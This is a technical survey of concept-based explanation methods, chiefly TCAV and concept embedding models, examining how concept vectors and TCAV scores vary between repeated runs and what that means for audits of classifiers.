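# Stability and robustness of concept-based explanations: TCAV and concept embedding models across repeated runs

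## Concepts as vectors, and what can change between runs

Concept-based explanations describe what a neural network does in words that people already use for the things it classifies. If an image classifier assigns a photograph to a species of gull, the explanation might list "grey wing" and "white belly" as concepts that raised the score for that species, and "striped tail" as one that would have lowered it. Somebody who knows birds can check this list against the photograph. Another common style of explanation highlights the pixels that influenced the result. To produce a concept-based explanation, a method has to tie each phrase to something inside the network. The methods covered here use a vector, which is a list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow. The vector for "grey wing" may point in a different direction when the same procedure is run again.

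A network processes an input in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The list that a layer produces for an input is that input's activation. If the list has 500 entries, each photograph becomes a point in a 500-dimensional space, and photographs of grey-winged birds may gather in one region of it. A linear separator is a flat boundary through that space (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) that separates the grey-winged birds from the other photographs as well as a flat boundary can. Fitting one requires concept labels, which record whether a concept is present in each image. Writing these labels takes a lot of human work, which *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) describes as a limit on how far label-based methods can scale. The survey also notes that some newer work uses language models to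 write the labels.

### Finding concepts in a finished network, or building them in

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which examines a trained network without changing it. An analyst collects concept examples (about 30 pictures of striped things from a search engine can be enough) and a set of random examples, runs both through the network, and fits a linear separator to the activations at one chosen layer. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the direction at right angles to the separator, pointing towards the concept examples. For each image of a class such as "zebra", the analyst then calculates whether moving its activation along the CAV would raise the zebra output. The TCAV score is the share of these images for which it would. TCAV's appeal is that it can test concepts that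 played no part in building the network. This also calls for care, because the fitting step always produces a CAV, even from a set of randomly chosen images, as Kim and colleagues point out.

A concept embedding model has its concepts from the start. It descends from the concept bottleneck model of Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, a network that first predicts labelled concepts and then predicts the class from those predictions alone. A radiologist who sees that such a model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur can correct that one value and watch the arthritis grade change. In the original design each concept is a single number. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, gave each concept a whole vector, which the network learns to produce during training and computes afresh for every input. So there is no single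 "white wings" vector in a concept embedding model; there are as many as there are photographs. Anyone who wants one vector per concept has to make it, for example by averaging over the training images that show the concept, as Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2024), in *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models*, do. They call the resulting set, one vector per concept from one run of a method, a concept basis. (The word "basis" is looser here than in linear algebra, since the vectors need not be independent.)

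### What can vary

With TCAV, the random examples are the most obvious thing to change between runs. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) describes a practitioner who gets a TCAV score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, for the same network and the same concept. A score of 0.5 is neutral, so only the first run supports the claim that the concept favours the class. Kim and colleagues already knew about this problem and refitted the CAV many times, typically 500, with new random examples. Concept embedding models don't use random examples, so they don't have this source of variation.

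The concept examples, or more generally the labelled data, can also change. Two people who both want a "dog" vector will rarely start from the same dog pictures. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) compared two standard collections of labelled photographs and found dogs in 12.0% of the images in Pascal and 0.5% of those in ADE20k. Any other differences between the collections also affect the separator. A concept embedding model is trained on the labelled data, so changing the data affects the entire network.

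Once fitted, a CAV is the same for every input, although the class output can respond to it differently from one input to the next. In a concept embedding model, the vector itself changes with the input. This is by design, but it means that two explanations can use the same term for different vectors.

Finally, researchers can retrain the network. Training involves random choices, and a number called the training seed fixes them. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, show how much the seed can affect explanations. They trained 200 copies of a language model for each of several text classification tasks and changed only the seed, which set the order of the training data, the neurons switched off at each step, and the initial weights of the final classifying part. They kept copies of equal accuracy, looked only at texts that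 all of these copies labelled the same way, and used an explanation method with no randomness of its own. When a single first name identified the class, the explanations were almost identical across copies. For a class with no such word, the typical correlation between one copy's explanation and the average of the others fell to around 0.7. The design isolates the effect of the seed well, but the explanations were word by word and did not involve concepts.

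How to read almost every result on this subject depends on whether the network was retrained or only the random examples were redrawn. A change in the explanation can reflect a change in the network only if the network was retrained. Two networks can reach the same accuracy by relying on different features, so two different explanations could both be right.

### What can be compared

"The explanation changed" can mean at least four things:

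- The concept predictions changed: the two runs find a grey wing in different photographs.
- The directions changed: the two "grey wing" vectors point different ways. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.
- The relations between concepts changed. Birds with grey wings tend to have grey tails, so one would hope to find those two vectors close together in every run. Raman and colleagues similarly expect "yellow head" to lie closer to "yellow neck" than to "green tail".
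- The importance scores changed: "grey wing" counts for a lot towards the species in one run and for little in the other.

Agreement on one of these doesn't carry over to the rest. The concept "rock" in the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues is a good example. They fitted one CAV for it on ADE20k and one on Pascal, in the same network. Both separators worked: given one image with rocks and one without, the first would rank the pair correctly about 93% of the time and the second about 83%. The cosine similarity between the two vectors was −0.024. In other words they were practically at right angles, and "rock" was not a freak, since the average over 32 concepts was below 0.1. This is less paradoxical than it sounds. A space with hundreds of dimensions has room for many boundaries that separate rocks from non-rocks tolerably well, and the incidental content of the training pictures can decide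 which one the fit lands on. (Each separator was scored on its own collection, so the figures don't establish that the two would agree picture by picture.)

The TCAV score can also vary between runs when the CAV barely changes. Wenkmann and Garreau prove that, under mild conditions, the variance of a CAV shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N as the number N of random examples grows, while the TCAV score may keep varying however large N gets. *α-TCAV* (2026) contains the same warning. This can happen because the score counts only whether moving along the CAV raises or lowers the class output, not by how much. For example, if moving along the "striped" direction very slightly raises the zebra output for all of a hundred zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 1. If a tiny change in that direction makes the movement very slightly lower the output for all of them, the score drops to 0.

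When papers report results for several seeds, they most often give accuracies. Koh and colleagues report concept errors of 3.1% to 3.4% on bird photographs for their three ways of training a bottleneck, and these errors vary little between seeds (two standard deviations are at most 0.2 percentage points). Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, using five seeds, find similarly high concept accuracy for all the concept-based models they compare. So concept predictions repeat well, but one has to measure separately whether the vectors behind them do.

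### Stability and robustness

Stability here means agreement between repeated runs that differ only in their random choices, such as the training seed or the draw of random examples. Robustness means agreement between results before and after a small change to the data. Both definitions follow Raman and colleagues, who apply them to relations between concepts and vary the training seed to test stability. The swap from ADE20k to Pascal is better seen as a test of whether a CAV represents the concept or is specific to the image collection, since the change is too large to fit strictly under either definition.

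Other papers use these words in different ways, so a method described as stable in an abstract may never have been tested across repeated runs. Loncour and colleagues also use "stability" for agreement across seeds. But Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptSMILE*, a study of explanations for retinal images, use "stability" for resistance to image artefacts and "consistency" for agreement between repeated runs. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) defines "concept stability" as the overlap between the concepts active for a clean picture and those active for the same picture after noise, blur or simulated weather, which is robustness under the definitions above. Sinha and Zhang use "robustness" mostly for resistance to changes that an attacker has chosen to do damage, a much harsher test than random noise.

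### Why an auditor needs explanations that repeat

An auditor uses concept explanations to find out whether a network relies on something it shouldn't. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on a certified skin-cancer network in which surgical pen marks on the skin cut the share of harmless lesions correctly cleared from 84.1% to 45.8%. An auditor would want to test for the concept "surgical marking" before a hospital uses such a network.

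Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, ran such a test with a known answer. They checked whether a skin-cancer network relied on a timestamp in the corner of the image. None of the network's training images contained the timestamp, so the timestamp's true importance was zero. They audited the same network with a series of datasets that differed in how often the timestamp coincided with another artefact. With classic CAVs, the timestamp's share of the total importance varied between 0.5% and 11% from one dataset to the next, so an auditor could have cleared the network or rejected it depending on which dataset they used.

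Developers often retrain networks and would like an audit of one version to apply, at least in part, to the next. Rahman and colleagues scored melanoma classifiers on seven concepts that dermatologists use, then compared the concept rankings between classifiers of the same design trained with different seeds. The average rank correlation (1 for the same order, 0 for no relation) was 0.32 with their own implementation of TCAV and 0.21 with a standard software package. The classifiers probably did not differ this much in the concepts they had learned to use, because two other methods gave more consistent rankings on the same classifiers. Editing one concept in a generated image and recording the change in output gave a correlation of 0.88, and regressing the output on concept scores gave 0.98. The regression figure warrants some caution, since regression picks up correlations in the test images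 that are the same for every classifier, and a method can give consistent results that are wrong. But if TCAV's rankings change this much between classifiers when other methods' rankings do not, a single TCAV ranking is weak evidence about which concepts a melanoma classifier uses.

### Four recurring datasets

Much of the evidence on relations between concepts comes from four image collections, which Raman and colleagues used together.

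- Coloured MNIST consists of handwritten digits in which each digit always has its own colour, so that the ten digit concepts and ten colour concepts pair off perfectly.
- dSprites consists of synthetic images of simple shapes that vary in size, position and orientation, and its concepts are only weakly correlated.
- CUB has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 commonly used attributes such as "grey wing"; Koh and colleagues cleaned its noisy labels by majority vote within each species, so that if most crows in the data have black wings, every crow gets the label "black wing".
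- *CheXpert* (2019) has 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients, with labels for 14 observations that a program extracted from the radiologists' written reports.

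## How TCAV turns activations into a direction and a score

TCAV first splits the trained network at a layer the analyst chooses. The first part maps an input $x$ to its activation $a(x)$, and the second part maps that activation to one output per class. The function $h_k$ maps the activation to the output for class $k$. Kim and colleagues use the logit as this output, which is the class score before the network converts scores into probabilities. Image networks usually arrange a layer's activations in a grid, which TCAV flattens into a vector. That vector has 100,352 entries for a late layer of ResNet50, a standard image classifier (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025, *FastCAV*).

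The rest of the procedure has four steps:

1. Run the concept examples and the random examples through the first part and collect their activations.
2. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two groups, and scale the resulting CAV, $v$, to length 1.
3. For each input of class $k$, compute the concept sensitivity
$$S(x) = \nabla h_k(a(x)) \cdot v.$$
The gradient $\nabla h_k$ lists how fast the class output rises as each number in the activation rises. Multiplying it entry by entry with $v$ and adding up gives the rate of change along the CAV.
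4. Compute the TCAV score, the share of the class's inputs $X_k$ with a positive sensitivity:
$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}.$$

The classifier's accuracy on held-out examples is a first check. If the classifier barely distinguishes striped pictures from random ones, the layer doesn't represent stripes in a form that a linear boundary can separate, and there is little point in continuing to step 3.

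Kim and colleagues also describe a relative version, which replaces the random examples with examples of other concepts, such as dotted and meshed textures when the concept is "striped". Many of their published scores are relative. A relative score depends on the chosen comparison concepts, so it isn't interchangeable with a score based on random examples.

### An example with two numbers per activation

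Suppose a layer produces only two numbers for each picture. Three striped pictures have the activations (5, 4), (6, 3) and (7, 5), and three random pictures have (1, 1), (2, 0) and (3, 2). The two numbers add up to at least 9 for every striped picture and at most 5 for every random one, so the line where they add up to 7 separates the groups. No other line leaves a wider gap. The direction perpendicular to this line, pointing towards the striped pictures, is (1, 1). Scaling it to length 1 gives the CAV for "striped", (0.707, 0.707).

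Now take five zebra photographs, with these gradients for the zebra output:

| Photograph | Gradient | Concept sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 2.12 |
| 2 | (0.5, 1) | 1.06 |
| 3 | (0.6, −0.7) | −0.07 |
| 4 | (−1, 0.5) | −0.35 |
| 5 | (1, −0.5) | 0.35 |

For the first photograph, the sum is 2 × 0.707 + 1 × 0.707 = 2.12. Three of the five sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.6.

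The gradients differ because the second part of the network is not linear, so how much one number matters depends on the others. If the second part were linear, as it is when the cut comes just before the logits, all five photographs would have the same gradient and the score could only be 0 or 1.

### What the score loses by keeping only the sign

The TCAV score depends on the sign of each photograph's response, not its size. Photograph 1's response is six times as strong as photograph 5's, but both add the same amount to the score. Photograph 3 has almost no response, but it lowers the score as much as photograph 4 does. Ranking concepts by TCAV score therefore doesn't show which have the largest effect, because two concepts can both score 1 even when one changes the class output a hundred times as much as the other.

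Averaging the sensitivities instead gives 0.62 here. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) defines a "magnitude TCAV score" this way, and Kim and colleagues mention the option of using magnitudes. But a single photograph with a huge gradient can dominate the average, and the scale of the average depends on the size of the activations, so values from different layers can't be compared. A share is easier to read because it always runs from 0 to 1.

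Two other limits come from the sensitivity itself, so they would also affect the average. A gradient describes an infinitely small step, and the output may change in the opposite direction over a step of realistic size. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2020) extends the method to account for this non-linearity. Sensitivity also doesn't indicate whether the concept is present in the photograph. For example, a photograph of a plain grey horse has a sensitivity to "striped", as does one of a zebra.

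Even so, the TCAV score tracked what networks relied on in a test where Kim and colleagues could roughly measure that reliance. They wrote captions onto pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks, each on data with a different share of wrong captions. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to see how much each had depended on the captions. For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the picture, and the TCAV score for the picture concept was high. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose as the training captions became less reliable, and so did the score for the picture concept. This was an easy test, though, because each concept either filled the picture or appeared in a printed caption.

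### Ways to fit the direction

"Fit a linear classifier" leaves a lot open, and one of the common methods isn't really a classifier at all.

- A linear support vector machine (SVM) looks for the boundary with the widest gap, as in the example above. Wenkmann and Garreau give it as the default in the original TCAV code. Only the examples at the edge of the gap or on the wrong side of it, the support vectors, determine the boundary. In real layers that is most of them: when Schmalwasser and colleagues separated 50 concept examples from 50 random ones in seven networks, 52% to 88% of the concept examples and 79% to nearly 100% of the random ones were support vectors.
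- Logistic regression models the probability that an activation $a$ belongs to a concept example as $\sigma(\alpha + \beta \cdot a)$, where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. It picks the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make the known labels most probable, minus a penalty for a long $\beta$. The direction of $\beta$ is the CAV.
- The difference of means skips the boundary and subtracts the average random activation from the average concept activation: $v \propto \bar a_{\text{concept}} - \bar a_{\text{random}}$. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, call it pattern-CAV.
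- FastCAV subtracts the average of all the examples, concept and random together, from the average concept activation.

FastCAV and pattern-CAV are the same method for TCAV's purposes. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) prove in *Concept Activation Vectors* that with equal numbers of concept and random examples, the FastCAV vector is exactly half the pattern-CAV, because the overall average lies halfway between the two group averages. With unequal numbers, the factor changes but stays positive, so in both cases the two vectors are identical once scaled to length 1.

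For the six activations in the example, the group averages are (6, 4) and (2, 1). Their difference is (4, 3), which gives the CAV (0.8, 0.6), about 8 degrees away from the SVM's. This changes photograph 3's sensitivity from −0.07 to 0.06, which raises the TCAV score from 0.6 to 0.8, while the average sensitivity only rises from 0.62 to 0.65. On these points, logistic regression approaches the SVM's direction when its penalty is very weak and the difference of means when it is very strong. Schnoor and colleagues derive the same strong-penalty limit for ridge regression, another common classifier. The penalty strength, which an analyst may never have looked at, can therefore change the score.

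Pahde and colleagues argue for the difference of means because unrelated variation in the activations can distort a classifier's weight vector. Suppose stripes raise only the first number of an activation, while bright lighting raises both. A classifier can then separate striped pictures better by subtracting some of the second number, which cancels the lighting. Its weight vector gets a negative second entry, even though stripes don't affect the second number. This helps detect stripes but can make TCAV's results misleading, because TCAV moves activations along the vector as if that were the effect of adding stripes. In a two-dimensional test, Pahde and colleagues built a network whose output did not respond to the concept. The difference of means correctly gave a sensitivity of 0, while the SVM's direction gave a sensitivity that depended on the angle of the unrelated noise.

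They also trained networks on synthetic birds in which a single body part defined each class and all other parts were random, so the networks had to use that part. With the difference of means, the scores were as far from 0.5 as possible in all three network designs, compared with only one for the classifier-based CAVs. But this measure ignores which side of 0.5 a score falls on, so by itself it wouldn't reveal a score on the wrong side. They also found that the difference of means lies closer to the "true" concept direction, but this is partly true by construction, since they define that direction as the change in activation between paired pictures with and without the concept. The difference of means also includes anything else that differs on average between the two sets, such as grass behind the striped animals. Still, the argument about cancelling looks right for TCAV, though Pahde and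 colleagues prefer a classifier for deciding whether a picture shows a concept.

In practice the methods give fairly similar directions, though not as similar as in the example. Schmalwasser and colleagues compared FastCAV with the SVM in seven large image networks and found average cosine similarities of 0.81 to 0.90, or angles of roughly 26 to 36 degrees. The conclusions from TCAV were mostly the same. For the class "ladybug", for example, both methods ranked "polka-dotted" and "striped" above "zigzagged". FastCAV was also 46 times faster on average. In 2.8% of cases, the two methods' accuracy in separating concept examples from random ones differed by more than 25 percentage points, more often in FastCAV's favour. In the worst case the paper describes, the SVM reached 95% and FastCAV 55% at one layer, probably because the two group averages were close together compared with the spread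 of the examples. The methods also differ in how much their directions vary between draws of random examples, which the next section covers.

### Concepts that no plane can separate

All of these methods assume that one direction leads from "not striped" to "striped". Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, point out that a network can learn to recognise animals without arranging its activations that way. For example, zebras might cluster around (1, 1), tigers around (−1, −1), lions around (1, −1) and cows around (−1, 1). A straight line separates any two of these species, so the network can tell them apart. No straight line separates the striped animals from the others, because each group occupies two opposite corners of a square. Both groups average (0, 0), so the difference of means is zero and has no direction. With real samples the averages would never match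 exactly, and the method would return a CAV made of sampling noise.

Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the direction with a region. They use a kernel, a function that is large when two activations are close together and small when they are far apart. For any point, one can average the kernel over the concept examples and subtract its average over examples without the concept. The result is positive where concept examples are denser. A support vector classifier with the same kernel draws a similar boundary from fewer examples. The concept activation region is the part of the space on the concept side of this boundary. In the animal example, the region would be two patches, one around the zebras and one around the tigers.

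A region has no single direction to move along, so TCAR uses a different score, the share of a class's inputs whose activations lie inside the region. Like the TCAV score, it runs from 0 to 1, but it measures whether the class and the concept overlap in activation space, not whether the concept affects the output. A network might represent stripes clearly without using them to score zebras. The TCAR score for "striped" could then be 1 even if the zebra output isn't sensitive to stripes for any input. A TCAR score of 0 means there is no overlap, while a TCAV score of 0 means the concept never raises the class output.

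### The original significance test

To weed out meaningless CAVs, Kim and colleagues run a statistical test on their repeated refits. With $n$ draws of random examples they have $n$ TCAV scores, with mean $\bar T$ and standard deviation $s$. A two-sided t-test then compares the mean with 0.5:

$$t = \frac{\bar T - 0.5}{s/\sqrt{n}}.$$

The neutral value is 0.5 because a random direction is as likely to point one way as the other. Kim and colleagues also halve the usual significance threshold, a Bonferroni correction for testing two hypotheses, and discard concepts that fail the test. At one layer of the image network GoogLeNet, "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed the significance test. Among the CAVs that passed, "striped" always ranked highest.

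The test checks only whether the average score over draws of random examples differs from 0.5, for these concept examples at this layer of this network. A significant result doesn't mean the difference is large. If 500 scores average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1, $t$ is about 4.5, which is highly significant even though the concept is practically neutral. With very few runs, even a large difference can fail the test. The usage example in the code that Kim and colleagues published sets the number of random experiments to 2, presumably to keep the demonstration quick. Two runs with scores of 0.8 and 0.9 give a $t$ of 7, but with only two runs $t$ must exceed about 25 to pass at a threshold of 0.025.

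A more serious weakness is that the concept examples stay the same in every refit. Suppose the "concept" is 30 randomly chosen pictures. Each new CAV points from a fresh set of random examples towards the same 30 pictures. If the CAV is a difference of means between sets of equal size, half of its variance comes from the fixed set, so two refits typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.5 instead of 0. Their scores can then be consistently high or consistently low, and a meaningless concept can pass the test. It would be better to compare the concept's scores with those of many different random sets, each used as the concept. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* does something similar, using a t-test to compare the concept's magnitude score with magnitude scores from random images, and *Robust Semantic Interpretability* also introduces a stricter test.

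The correction for two hypotheses is also small for the way people use TCAV. An analyst who tries ten concepts at nine layers runs 90 tests, and at a threshold of 0.025 about two would pass by chance even if the test were otherwise sound. The test also can't show whether other pictures of stripes, another layer or a retrained network would have given the same answer, however many times the analyst redraws the random examples.

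## Why the direction and the score vary on one fixed network

If an analyst keeps the network, the layer and the concept examples fixed but draws new random examples for each run, any difference between runs comes from that draw and any randomness added by the fitting software. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Martin, 2019), a Cambridge master's thesis that proposed a "Robust TCAV", tested the concept "striped" for the class "zebra" in the image network Inception v3. The test used ten sets of 50 random images and ten ways of choosing which examples to train on. Swapping the set of random images changed the score far more than changing the choice of training examples. At one late layer, the TCAV score averaged 0.48 with a standard deviation of 0.28, so one run could easily give 0.2 and the next 0.8.

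Martin recommended using the difference of means and a larger set of random images, but had no theory of how quickly more images would help. Wenkmann and Garreau provided one at ICML 2026, where they proved the 1/N rate mentioned earlier.

### How fast the direction settles

The difference of means is simple enough to work out by hand. The CAV, before scaling, is $v_N = \bar x - \bar z_N$, the average concept activation minus the average of $N$ random activations. The variance of an average of $N$ independent draws is $1/N$ times the variance of a single draw, and the variances of two independent averages add up. This gives the formula that Schnoor and colleagues state for the covariance of the CAV:

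$$\text{Cov}(v) = \frac{\Sigma_{\text{random}}}{N} + \frac{\Sigma_{\text{concept}}}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of concept examples and each $\Sigma$ records how much the entries of an activation vary, separately and together. Wenkmann and Garreau treat the concept examples as fixed, so $\bar x$ is a constant and the second term disappears. Adding up the variances of all the entries gives the total variance, $\text{tr}(\Sigma_{\text{random}})/N$.

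Suppose the random activations in the earlier two-number example vary independently around their average of (2, 1), with a variance of 1 in each entry. With N random examples, the total variance of the CAV is then 2/N, which is 0.67 for three examples and 0.0067 for 300.

Logistic regression has no such shortcut, because the effect of each random example on the fit depends on all the others. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore ask what happens when $N$ grows without limit while the $n$ concept examples stay the same. This resembles practice, where labelled concept examples are scarce (about 50 per concept in Broden, a standard collection) and random images cost almost nothing. They make four assumptions:

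- Random examples surround the average concept activation. Whichever way one looks from that average, a certain share of the random examples lies in that direction.
- The intercept of the regression falls at the right rate. As random examples come to outnumber concept examples, the baseline odds that an input is a concept example have to shrink in proportion to 1/N.
- The fitted CAV approaches some fixed limit.
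- Very large activations are rare. Any layer with bounded activations satisfies this.

Write $\beta_N$ for the CAV fitted with $N$ random examples, before scaling, and $\beta_\infty$ for its limit. The theorem is that

$$\sqrt{N}\,(\beta_N - \beta_\infty) \to \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma).$$

For large $N$, the gap between the fitted CAV and its limit follows a bell-shaped distribution with covariance $\Sigma/N$. Under one more technical condition, which stops rare extreme fits from dominating the variance, the total variance falls as $1/N$, so using ten times as many random examples cuts the variance to a tenth and the typical error to about a third. Wenkmann and Garreau also derive the $1/N$ rate for the SVM and prove an upper bound that shrinks at the same rate for a version of Crabbé and van der Schaar's concept activation regions.

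The result depends heavily on the third assumption, that the CAV has a limit. The theorem gives only the speed at which the CAV approaches it. The limit can also still include the grass behind the striped animals, and more random examples would then make the runs agree on a direction that includes the grass, not remove it.

### Why the score can keep changing

A photograph's gradient doesn't change between runs, so the variance of its concept sensitivity also falls as 1/N. The TCAV score, though, depends only on the sign of each photograph's sensitivity.

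Suppose a photograph's sensitivity approaches $\mu$ as $N$ grows, and has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt N$ between draws. If the sensitivity is normally distributed, *α-TCAV* gives the probability of a positive sign as

$$p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt N\,\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $t$. The photograph contributes a 1 or a 0 to the score, and this contribution has variance $p(1-p)$, which is largest, at 1/4, when $p$ is one half.

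The table shows how often the sign is wrong, meaning that it differs from the sign of $\mu$, when $\sigma = 1$.

| Random examples | μ = 0.1 | μ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 49% |
| 100 | 16% | 46% |
| 300 | 4% | 43% |
| 10,000 | practically never | 16% |
| 100,000 | practically never | 0.1% |

If $\mu$ is exactly 0, the sensitivity gets closer to 0 as the analyst uses more random examples, but it is still positive half the time.

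Wenkmann and Garreau use this to explain why the variance of the TCAV score often levels off in their experiments. Some inputs of the class lie on or near the point where the sign changes, and these "borderline points" keep flipping after the CAV has almost stopped moving. They offer this as an intuition, and the table suggests that it needs tightening. An input near zero does settle eventually. Only an input at exactly zero never does, and that would be quite a coincidence, because its gradient would have to be at a perfect right angle to the limiting CAV. (A gradient of zero doesn't cause flips, because the sensitivity is then zero for every CAV and the input never counts as positive.)

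So a permanent plateau should be rare, but a very long one can easily occur. With $\mu = 0.01$, going from 10 to 300 random examples only reduces the share of wrong signs from 49% to 43%, which would look flat to someone who stopped at 300.

Results in *α-TCAV* fit this reading. The experiments used the CUB bird photographs and a ResNet-18 image network with a newly trained classification head. They covered ten attributes and ten species, with 250 redraws of both the concept examples and the random examples per setting. As the total number of examples, N, rose from 40 to 400, the variance of the CAV fell roughly as 1/N. The variance of the ordinary TCAV score also fell, though generally more slowly.

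### Why the flips don't cancel within a run

Random sign flips often don't average out, even across hundreds of photographs of a class, because every photograph in a run uses the same CAV. If a new draw of random examples tilts the CAV slightly towards grass, the sensitivities of all the borderline zebra photographs for which the network's output responds to grass can change sign together.

Suppose 20 of 100 zebra photographs have a limiting sensitivity of exactly zero. The standard deviation of the TCAV score would be 0.02 if the signs of those 20 sensitivities flipped independently, and 0.10 if they all flipped together. With 10,000 photographs and the same share of borderline cases, the standard deviation would fall to 0.002 for independent flips but stay at 0.10 if the signs all flipped together.

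Real cases lie somewhere between these extremes. For two inputs at exactly zero, whose sensitivities have correlation $\rho$ between draws, a standard result for normal variables gives the covariance of their contributions as

$$\frac{\arcsin \rho}{2\pi}.$$

This covariance is 1/4 for inputs that always flip together and 1/12 for a correlation of 0.5. The standard deviation of the score is 0.06 if every pair of the 20 borderline zebras has a correlation of 0.5. $N$ doesn't appear in the formula, because more random examples shrink both sensitivities in the same proportion and leave their correlation unchanged. Pairs of borderline inputs account for most of the variance because they far outnumber single inputs. This is the central step in Wenkmann and Garreau's argument that the score can keep varying.

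Each run has its own CAV, so the tilt towards grass in one run is independent of the tilt in the next. Averaging the scores across runs therefore reduces the effect of these tilts.

### What the experiments found

Wenkmann and Garreau varied the number of random examples from 10 to 300. At each value they fitted 50 CAVs, drawing the random examples from a pool of between 1,000 (images) and 50,000 (texts), and they repeated the whole procedure ten times. They covered four types of data:

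- **Images:** ImageNet photographs with concepts such as "striped" and "dotted", mainly in the network ResNet-50, with further tests on GoogLeNet, MobileNetV3 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16.
- **Tables:** a small network that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000, with "male" and "female" as concepts.
- **Text:** film reviews, with groups of positive, negative and neutral adjectives as concepts, in a BERT sentiment classifier and the language model SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct.
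- **Images with text:** the vision-language models CLIP and LLaVA-1.5. For CLIP, the similarity between a picture and the phrase "a photo of a zebra" replaced the class output.

They report that the variance of the CAV fell approximately as 1/N everywhere, while the variance of the TCAV score stayed roughly constant in most settings. The curves they fitted give a more mixed picture. Each has the form $a/N + b$, where $b$ is a floor that more random examples don't reduce. These are the values of the fitted curves for one layer of ResNet-50:

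| Method | CAV variance, N = 10 | CAV variance, N = 300 | Standard deviation of score, N = 10 | Standard deviation of score, N = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Logistic regression | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| SVM | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

If the variance of the CAV fell exactly as 1/N, it would drop by a factor of 30. With the difference of means it drops by a factor of 21, and by a factor of 30 at the next layer tested. The factor is 7 with logistic regression and only 1.6 with the SVM. The SVM's direction barely becomes more stable in this range, so its score would hardly become more stable either, even without borderline inputs.

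The software may be part of the reason. The usual SVM code goes through the examples in random order and stops before reaching the exact solution, so two fits to identical data can differ, as Martin noticed in 2019. Wenkmann and Garreau found that the random starting point of the fit made almost no difference, but they tested this with logistic regression on the income data. It's also possible that the floors are not real. The theorem describes very large $N$, and 300 random examples against a few dozen concept examples isn't a very lopsided ratio. A variance still falling slowly can look like a floor over such a short range.

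How much the remaining variation matters depends on the network. On ResNet-50, a standard deviation of 0.04 would rarely change a conclusion. In a later layer of the BERT classifier, the fitted curve for logistic regression gives a standard deviation of 0.15 at 300 random examples. For "male" in one hidden layer of the income network, the SVM's curve gives 0.32, which makes a single score close to useless. The highest possible value is 0.5, for a score that is 0 in half of the runs and 1 in the other half. With the difference of means, the standard deviation in the same BERT layer is 0.04 and the fitted floor is practically zero, so changing the fitting method can remove most of the plateau.

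### More random examples or more runs

For uses that need the direction itself, such as steering a model or removing a bias, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend the difference of means with as many random examples as the budget allows. For a TCAV score, they recommend averaging the scores from several runs, each with a moderate number of random examples. The variance of an average of $s$ independent scores is $1/s$ times the variance of one, whatever causes the variation. When they divided 2,000 random images among more runs, the variance of the average score fell.

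*α-TCAV* contains an objection to splitting a fixed budget like this. Each run gets fewer examples, so each CAV is noisier, and noisier CAVs push the expected score towards 0.5. Take a photograph with $\mu/\sigma = 0.1$ and a budget of 400 examples:

| | Average contribution to the score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| One run with 400 examples | 0.98 | 0.15 |
| Ten runs with 40 each | 0.74 | 0.14 |
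| Ten runs with 400 each | 0.98 | 0.05 |

Splitting the budget barely steadies this photograph's contribution and moves it far from the correct value of 1. Splitting is worthwhile for a photograph at exactly zero, because it cuts the standard deviation from 0.50 to 0.16 and leaves the average at 0.5. Over a whole class, errors in opposite directions can partly cancel, so the effect on the TCAV score is usually smaller than in the table.

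The disagreement matters most when random examples are limited. Random photographs are usually plentiful, so researchers can use the approach in the last row of the table, keeping the number of examples per run high and adding runs, though this takes more computing time. The objection is stronger for a small medical collection, where even random examples are scarce.

*α-TCAV* also proposes a score without the jump at zero. For each input, one divides the sensitivity $S$ by its estimated standard deviation $\tau$ between draws and adds $\Phi(\kappa S/\tau)$ to the total, instead of 1 or 0. A clearly positive sensitivity still counts as nearly 1, but one close to zero counts as about a half. The constant $\kappa$ sets how sharp the transition is, and two values have a useful meaning:

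- With $\kappa = 1$, each contribution is the probability that the input's true sensitivity is positive, for somebody who had no prior opinion about it.
- With $\kappa = 1/\sqrt{s-1}$, the score has the same expected value as an average over $s$ runs that split the budget, but needs only one CAV. Its variance is never larger, and for an input at zero it is about a third smaller.

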